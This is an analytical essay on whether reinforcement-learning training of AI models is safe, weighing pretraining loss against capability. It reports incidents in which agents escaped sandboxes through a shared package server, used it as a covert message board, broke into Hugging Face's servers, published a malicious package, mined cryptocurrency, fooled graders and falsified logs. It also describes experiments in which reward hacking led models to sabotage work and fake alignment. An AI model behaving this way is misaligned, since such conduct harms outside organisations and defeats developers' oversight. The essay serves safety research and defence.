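The first line also averages over an uneven period, since most of the fall in loss between 2022 and 2025 came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

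Part of the flat stretch could be an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 1,000 tokens instead of 1,100, each token carries more information, so a model that predicts the file as well as before would have a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.91. The change could hide a real gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain why loss hardly moved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

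Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI calls its test set small. The test set also comes from OpenAI's code, and Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on this test without making them better at prediction in general.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

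In his reply for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan accepts that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that this loss does not depend on RL at all, and he uses several older models to show how much it can miss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

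| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points, while the loss fell by 0.002, or about five weeks of pretraining progress at OpenAI's pre-2026 pace. OpenAI probably built all three on one base model. The Sonnets' losses are consistent with Ord's assumption that Anthropic also built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its predecessor, although two different base models could have the same loss by coincidence.

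The most informative row is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI gave a much larger pretraining run but did not train as a reasoning model. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, equal to about 15 months of progress at the old pace, and its score is 10 points higher. The training and longer reasoning that turned GPT-4o's base model into o3 raised the score by more than twice as much.

These comparisons are compatible with Pachocki's "harnessing" claim, which is about where an ability originates. The index measures what a model does when tested, so it would still rise by 22 points if GPT-4o's base model already had all the abilities that o3 shows and RL only made o3 use them reliably. The experiments with many attempts per problem address the claim more directly. The table is stronger evidence against the version of premise 2 that matters for safety, that a developer who has examined the base model already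 knows roughly how capable the finished one will be. Someone who knew only the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have picked the wrong one as the more capable.

The table lacks the most useful comparison, a model that combines GPT-4.5's base with o3's RL. If the two gains simply added up, this model would score 159, and 22 points of its 32-point lead over GPT-4o (69%) would come from training after pretraining. But in the chess experiments, RL raised scores faster in models with more pretraining. If the same held here, the combined model would score above 159, and the excess would depend on both stages, so assigning it to one of them would be a matter of convention.

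### How much of the gap is reinforcement learning

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is probably right, but other things changed too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the acceleration in capability to around the time developers used more RL in post-training, let models write out long reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer. All three changes came within a few months, so we can't tell from their timing how much each contributed.

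One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions. If so, the gain was concentrated in the kinds of work that developers trained on, and an index of other benchmarks would overstate how widely it applies. But the limits on attempts and tools may themselves explain some of the difference, since reasoning models do especially well without such limits.

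Test conditions affect the index in a similar way. METR notes that both Epoch's index and METR's own let models use output tokens flexibly. A reasoning model can raise its score by writing at length before answering. If every model had to answer in the same few hundred tokens, o3's lead over GPT-4o would presumably shrink, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over its predecessor did in Ord's comparison. But o3 also gained its skill with long answers after pretraining.

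Gains made after pretraining did not necessarily come from RL, since imitation and mid-training can also raise a model's score. For instance, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, released before Anthropic had a reasoning model, scored three points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the table doesn't show what produced the gain. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is therefore best read as an upper limit on what RL added.

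### A test on open-weight models

Kaplan could choose his examples, and a few well-chosen pairs can make any measure look bad. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried a more systematic comparison in November 2026, using models whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and computed the loss of each one's base model himself. He corrected for differences in tokenizers and used only text published after all the models' training data ended. He then fitted a linear formula:

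$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, $L$ is the loss of its base model, and $t$ is its release date. The coefficient $c$, the yearly improvement among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

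The formula predicts the scores well ($R^2 = 0.90$), and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code. This partly addresses Ord's objection to OpenAI's test set, but it shows only that the choice of test set matters little for open-weight models.

Ivanov's estimate of about half is much lower than the table suggests for OpenAI, where nearly all the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came without a lower loss. One reason is that the models in his estimate all reason at length already, so it leaves out the first jump from chatbots to reasoning models. Another is that open-weight developers were still improving their pretraining in 2025, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat apart from GPT-4.5.

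Ivanov's estimate covers every improvement outside pretraining, not only RL. An open-weight developer can train its model on the output of a stronger one, as Nvidia and Microsoft did, and the benefit would count toward the 52%. Errors in the loss measurements would also tend to inflate the estimate. If $L$ is a noisy measure of base model quality, the fit gives it too little weight and attributes some of the effect of better pretraining to the release date, because later models tend to be better pretrained. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models.

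### Whether pretraining is catching up

The newest model in Kaplan's table is o3, which was released ten months before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in February 2026. His pairs therefore don't show how much of the capability of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 comes from pretraining and how much from RL.

One fairly ordinary explanation for the new pace is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and unused computing power in quick succession, so the steep line need not continue.

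According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR also found that part of this difference may come from OpenAI's loss having been flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling. A developer whose loss never stalled would show a smaller change in slope. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Anthropic's apparent speedup suggests that OpenAI's catching up may not be the whole explanation.

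If pretraining suddenly improved and everything else continued as before, capability should have started rising faster. METR looked for this and found no matching change in trend in either Epoch's index or its own. On December 5, three of its researchers proposed an explanation in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. They think models differ in the quality of the base model and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. In the years when pretraining loss was flat, better use of long outputs could have kept scores rising. In 2026, a better base model could have accounted for more of the improvement, with overall capability still rising at about the same rate.

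If that is right, simple arithmetic limits how much pretraining contributed before the break. Suppose the index rose by $G$ points a year both before and after it, and that each unit of loss is always worth $b$ points. Pretraining's share of the yearly improvement was then

$$\frac{0.022\,b}{G} \text{ before the break and } \frac{0.156\,b}{G} \text{ after it.}$$

Unless everything else made the models worse, the share after the break can't exceed 100%, so the share before it can't exceed $0.022/0.156$, or 14%. With METR's range of four to ten times, the limit is between 10% and 25%.

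This shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because the assumption of a constant $b$ is doubtful. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 would have added about 56 points a year, but Epoch puts the whole frontier's improvement at 16.6 points a year on its similar index. The same reduction in loss may now add far fewer points than it did for GPT-4.5, later training may have produced much of GPT-4.5's lead, or the benchmarks may no longer measure all of the improvement. METR had reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

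Anthropic's capability scores may instead reflect a growing contribution from RL. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observed that the rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but at Anthropic only in late 2025. Other people had attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist asked whether it came from large-scale RL on reasoning, a year later than at OpenAI. This explanation is plausible and would predict similar changes in slope. It is not established, since Anthropic has not published its RL compute, and its first reasoning model came out in February 2025, well before the change. If it is correct, RL's contribution was growing at Anthropic shortly before pretraining's contribution began to grow at OpenAI.

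The records firmly support the claim that nearly all of OpenAI's measured improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining, and RL was probably the largest part of it. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Pretraining's share of new improvement at OpenAI has probably risen, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it now exceeds half.

A rising share for pretraining would also support the inert-pretraining reply less than it seems to. These shares measure how much each stage contributes to the improvement from one generation of models to the next, but the safety of a training run depends on how much a single model changes between its base checkpoint and its release. Even a good new base model has not been through RL, so apart from what it picks up from saved logs, it has to gain in its own run whatever reliability and persistence its predecessor gained in an earlier one. The change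 from base checkpoint to release was probably larger than 22 points for o3, because GPT-4o's 127 is the score of a finished chatbot, not of its base model. A lower pretraining loss also means that the model is more capable when RL starts and it begins to issue commands.

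## What models have done during reinforcement learning runs

An unreleased model can cause trouble at three stages. In training, it acts in sandboxes while its weights are changing. In evaluations, the developer tests a checkpoint with fixed weights. In internal use, employees give the model real work before its release. The inert-pretraining reply is about training. The most damaging incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in the summer of 2026 happened during evaluations, but the largest mainly involved a model that had already learned some of the relevant habits in training.

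### OpenAI's training runs in May 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the investigation, OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had been getting around their restrictions since the spring.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes. Some had filtered internet access and others were supposed to have none. Many still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package server where they could download it. The agents shared one login to this server, which let them upload files as well as download them.

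On May 8, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

On May 12, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that agents in other sandboxes might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. This experiment had filtered internet access, and the agent searched public sites, then tried to get the file from Hugging Face using another person's access.

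Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server without permission, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, two weeks after the first note, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. The openings remained, and OpenAI's timeline lists more unauthorized connections through the server in June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

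The message board also gave the agents a shared memory across episodes, which are usually kept separate. The package server was outside the sandboxes, and what the agents wrote there remained when an episode ended.

OpenAI is the only source for these events, and its account is inconsistent and incomplete in places. In the main text, OpenAI places the May 12 note in a training run, but in the timeline it says the file was missing from an "evaluation". It describes some of the May 26 activity only as part of an unrelated research workload, without giving the stage. It states plainly that the habit of using the server to reach the internet developed during the training of the model that later drove the intrusion. A company has little reason to invent such a story about itself, so the basic facts are probably right.

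### Cheating that earned a reward

OpenAI then reviewed millions of past episodes from training and evaluations, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The review showed that training had rewarded some of this behavior.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to read the hidden copy, pasted it into its submission and got a positive reward. In another task, the agent had to publish a post on an imitation social media site and make it show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, gained full control of it, changed the time directly and again got a positive reward.

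Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Models are especially likely to learn it from tasks with no honest solution, because only cheating can succeed and methods such as GRPO reinforce rare successes especially strongly.

According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. In one of these runs, agents also probed the surrounding computer systems more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The vast majority of the cheating was milder and usually meant finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. Developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts like these, which makes it hard to say what counts as cheating.

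These trends are consistent with rewards having taught the behavior, but they don't prove it. A model also becomes more skilled during RL, and a more skilled model would find more opportunities even if it were no more inclined to look for them.

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. It thinks the notes between agents arose because the models generalized from this to improvised channels. In rare cases, models used these channels during training to contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from, even when the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the habit.

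### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The intrusion happened during an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and use a flaw in software. OpenAI ran the evaluation without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release it.

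Agents in this evaluation took administrator control of the package server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and its message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The server broke down on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

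On July 8, agents reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI got an alert about related activity on July 19 and realized a day later that its own models were responsible for the break-in. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

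Training and evaluation are linked here because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet route were open. After OpenAI closed both, the model's agents found a new way to leave notes on the rebuilt server. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

The evaluation also gave agents a reason to look for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

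$$\frac{0.93/0.22}{0.07/0.78} \approx 47$$

Some of this difference may come from how long the agents worked. An agent with no solution keeps working, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. But persistence would lead to trouble in training in the same way, by keeping agents working for longer.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account of the July events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, but they say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

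They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could have done alone everything the agents did together.

OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. The accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts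 they evaluated. Both could be true if the agents disguised what a command did without changing the log itself, but neither account settles this.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier events in training. The independent evidence therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the research model did in July, but not its account of how the model came to behave that way.

### Alibaba's ROME agent

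*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an earlier case involving a much less capable model, ROME, an open-source coding agent that a team at Alibaba built from a Qwen model. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems.

The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several runs. When the team compared their times with its RL records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode the agent had opened a remote connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or necessary to complete them.

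That makes ROME harder to explain than OpenAI's cases, where the agents were at least trying to finish a task. The Alibaba team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of RL, but it doesn't show that the actions ever improved a score. An agent could also start mining unintentionally, for example by installing a software package with a hidden miner. The team's logs show the agent making the tool calls that led to the traffic, but they would show that even if the mining were accidental. Such an accident is a less natural explanation for the remote connection than for the mining.

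The account takes up only a few paragraphs of a long technical report and gives no dates, episode counts or logs. It is decent evidence that a model's actions during RL reached beyond its sandbox, because the alert came from a separate security system, but poor evidence about why. The team says its sandboxes restrict network access but doesn't explain how the traffic got past the restrictions.

### Anthropic's training runs and evaluations

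The training-stage cases in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had no reported effect outside the training system, but they show more clearly how a bad habit develops. In February 2026, during RL for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because it had generalized from tasks that did. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments.

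By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, and during that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors, so faulty environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning, which is the main evidence investigators use afterwards.

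Anthropic's most serious cases came from evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and left them connected to the internet by mistake, although the model was told it had no internet access. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another incident, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

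The inert-pretraining reply relies on evaluations like these to catch a dangerous model. But when developers test a model's hacking ability, they usually switch off some of the safeguards and give the model a reason to attack something, so the test itself can cause harm if the sandbox fails.

| Case | Stage | Time until the developer noticed | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported December 2025 | Training | Not stated | None published |
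| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Training | Probably about three days, from the length of the rollback | None published |
| OpenAI's first message board, May 2026 | Training | About two weeks after the first note | None published |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, June 2026 | Evaluation | One day to the first alert, nine to the discovery of its extent | Not the focus of Wijk and colleagues |
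| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Evaluation | 11 days after agents reached the internet | Wijk and colleagues |
| Four Anthropic incidents, 2026 | Evaluation | About seven months for the one in January | METR agreed to investigate |

### Experiments on reward hacking

Developers use RL to teach models how to behave as well as how to perform tasks. Kaplan describes it as the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A faulty environment could therefore teach bad behavior just as effectively, and Anthropic has run experiments to find out how far such behavior generalizes.

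In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They continued training a pretrained model on a mixture of 99% ordinary text and 1% invented documents. These documents described ways to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments, such as making a program exit early with a code that the test system counts as success. After this step, the model still cheated less than 1% of the time and did no worse than the original model on tests of misalignment. The researchers then trained it with RL on real coding environments where those cheats worked.

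The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When they had it work on code from their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

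Three changes reduced the effect: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated on almost every task, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that cheating harms a model's general conduct most when the model learns it as something forbidden.

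Because the researchers had planted documents about the cheats, their experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided. It does show that RL changed the model's conduct, since the documents alone had no significant effect on it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, followed up the study without using Anthropic's environments and also reported some emergent misalignment. The researchers released their code.

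A second experiment at Anthropic more closely resembled the incidents of that summer. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be cheated. The researchers then put the model in scenarios based on the recent incidents and used another language model to simulate the computer systems.

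The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies to steal an answer key. In one simulation it did so after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint where this training began never made an unauthorized attack, so testing only that checkpoint would not have revealed the problem.

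The comparison with the starting checkpoint addresses much of the doubt about OpenAI's rising trends, because that checkpoint came from the same model and faced the same simulations. It doesn't show how much reward hacking contributed to the real incidents. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose bad environments, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of the environments in its production mix, and some of those were merely broken. Anthropic's production models behaved less badly in the same simulations.

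In August, Anthropic said it suspected that faulty environments had contributed to its own incidents. Its later assessment gives this only limited support. Anthropic looked for the origin of one failure, Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and found no single cause in training. Models reasoned this way in some RL episodes, but not more often as training continued. Adding more alignment tasks to RL made this reasoning less common.

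### Frequency, intent and severity

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from RL environments. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about misbehavior that didn't involve internet access. The result also depends on how accurately Claude reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

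No developer has published enough data to calculate a rate for RL in general. In the July evaluations, 1,200 of "tens of thousands" of agents used the message board, which is at most about 6%, but OpenAI had given those agents hacking tasks with most safeguards removed. The rate is presumably far lower in ordinary training tasks, but even a low rate can produce many cases. A run of 1,000 steps, each as large as Xiaomi's, would have about 25 million episodes. If one episode in a million led to unauthorized access to an outside system, that run would have about 25 such cases.

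Intent is harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from what the models wrote. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their chains of thought. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Reasoning in which a model admits to cheating is probably more reliable than reasoning that excuses it. By that standard, the evidence from OpenAI is fairly strong, because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack although they recognized it as unethical and outside their task.

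Most of the evidence suggests that the models were pursuing a high score on the current task, not a hidden long-term plan. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model tried to preserve itself or pursue rewards beyond the current episode. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. Some of the July agents are a partial exception, because they risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents that do this are harder to predict than agents that only try to pass. Wijk and colleagues attribute the behavior partly to a general inclination to help their peers.

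The agents stole private code and data from a real company, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data and did not describe any agent copying model weights, one of the dangers METR had raised. OpenAI's internal barriers were not strong enough to explain why the agents did not do more harm. On July 19, agents in an evaluation gained administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research environment, including access to many of its stored secrets, and used it to work on their assigned hacking tasks. These cases do not show what a model with broader aims would have done with the same access, or whether RL on longer tasks will produce such a model.

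## Can the claim that training is safe be repaired?

Models now act during a substantial part of their training, and some have reached systems outside their sandboxes while doing so. The inert-pretraining reply therefore fails as it stands, but its practical conclusion, that a developer can test a model before it has a real chance to do harm, might still be true for other reasons. There are five main arguments for that conclusion.

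### Sealed sandboxes

In arguing against SB 1047, Howard counted a model as deployed once its developer connected it to external systems, which suggests one way to repair the claim. If the model's commands run on a computer connected to nothing else, and the training system erases that computer after scoring the attempt, only the change in the weights remains, and RL affects the outside world no more than pretraining does.

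This argument works for a perfectly sealed computer. Developers can come close to that for many tasks, since a model doesn't need the internet to repair a date parser. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require virtual machines for high-risk code. It also put one set of network restrictions around the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster, and it is isolating or replacing the shared services in between. The design is meant to work even if an attacker already controls one part of the system.

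But the argument relies on a claim about engineering instead of a fact about the training method. A pretraining program discards the model's predictions even if the company's network security is terrible, whereas a sandbox works only if the staff have closed every route out, including indirect ones. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July either, but they got out through a server that staff had provided for installing software.

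Small weaknesses matter because training runs are so large. Suppose that 25 of a run's 25 million episodes include a serious attempt to escape, and that the sandbox stops each attempt with 99% reliability. The chance of at least one escape is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. A second barrier that is equally reliable and fails independently would reduce this to about 0.25%. This supports layered security, but independence is an optimistic assumption because a flaw in a shared server is available to every agent at the same time.

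In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an outside investigator of the July events, called relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She said agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. OpenAI is more hopeful in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It expects models to do most security work soon, so that its defenses improve along with the agents. This could work, but the defenders have to find each important flaw before the agents do.

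OpenAI's safeguards may already have failed to catch an escape. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, describes OpenAI halting training, evaluation and tool use for its top models from September 20, after another sandboxed model reached the internet. If the summary is accurate, this happened about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger isolation. OpenAI was still moving work to the new systems in August, so the model could have escaped from an older one.

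### Abilities that come from pretraining

Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness the intelligence produced by pretraining suggests a different repair. If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the base checkpoint already has every dangerous ability the finished model will have. The developer could look for those abilities there, before the model takes any action in training. According to 机器之心, Pachocki values tracking pretraining loss partly because developers can measure it before they start the potentially risky RL stage.

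The experiments with repeated attempts give this some support on short problems, where base models often succeed if they get enough tries. But on a long task such as a 200-step attack, a base model that fails at one step in twenty would almost certainly fail every test, and a modest gain in reliability during RL could then make the attack practical. Even if this counts as elicitation, it happens during the stage in which the model issues commands. The developer could try to bring out the ability earlier with a little extra training, but testing the result would still mean letting a capable model act in a sandbox.

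The argument also leaves out whether a model is inclined to use its skills, since one that can break into a server does no harm if it never tries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' improvised communication to their training, and Qi and colleagues' model made no unauthorized attacks before its RL on faulty environments. Even if all the skill in these cases came from pretraining, much of the tendency to misuse it seems to have come from later training. When the programmer Willison (2026) read OpenAI's first timeline of the incident in August, he similarly suspected that the key to what went wrong was that it had happened while OpenAI was training a new model.

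### Stronger base models

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026. If pretraining supplies more of a model's ability, a developer needs less RL to reach a given level, and the model acts in fewer episodes before training ends. This argument is a reconstruction, but Kaplan has published evidence that would strengthen it.

Anthropic post-trained four models as a group and then ran an automated audit of each one's behavior, in which a lower score means less misalignment. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base model, scored 2.67. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes this to more capable base models generalizing better from alignment training.

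With only four models, this order would occur by chance one time in 24 even if the strength of the base made no difference. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognized the audit. The scores also measure only the finished models, not what each model did in its first thousand episodes, before it had learned much from alignment training.

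The larger problem is that developers don't stop at a given level of capability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was planning its largest frontier RL run while its pretraining loss was falling faster than before. A better base model starts such a run more skilled at everything, including finding flaws in software. Fewer episodes would give the agent fewer chances to do harm, but it would be more capable each time.

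Better pretraining may also make the agent harder to monitor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well. That should help them recognize a suspicious command, but they can't read reasoning that the agent never writes down.

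### Half-trained models on narrow tasks

In 2023, Barak wasn't worried about an AI "escaping" in the near future. A fuller version of his view, again a reconstruction, would be that a half-trained model filling in a spreadsheet has neither the skill nor a reason to do serious damage.

Considerable evidence supports the claim. In the sandbox, the model normally has no access to its own weights and no memory of earlier attempts, and no developer has reported an agent copying its weights. The intrusion into Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, some with far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells to customers.

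But models make most of their gains well before an RL run ends. On Khatri and colleagues' curve with $B = 2$, a run that ends at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ has achieved 80% of the possible gain halfway through its compute and 94% by the end. Since $0.80/0.94 \approx 0.85$, the model has at least 85% of the run's total improvement throughout the second half, which also contains half of the episodes if they stay the same length.

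A narrow task also limits an agent's goal much more than the actions it might take to reach it. For example, the agent that tried to break through OpenAI's package server on May 8 was working on a spreadsheet. Short tasks give better protection, because OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox. However, developers are making tasks longer.

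This defense fails roughly when a model can find unknown flaws in the software around it, because an agent whose task is blocked can then break into a system to get what it needs. OpenAI's rules suggest that by the middle of 2026 it no longer considered a model's immaturity enough protection. The company now requires monitoring in all tool-using RL for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion. On August 7 it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, and it added further restrictions.

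The defense may still hold for the worst outcomes. To copy itself and keep running elsewhere, a model would need access to its weights and an aim that lasted beyond one episode, and no reported case shows both.

### Records and shutdowns

OpenAI's plans since August rely heavily on recording what models do and stopping them when necessary. RL is well suited to this because calculating the update requires every token of an attempt, so the developer has a complete record of what the model wrote. The developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In a retrospective test, OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

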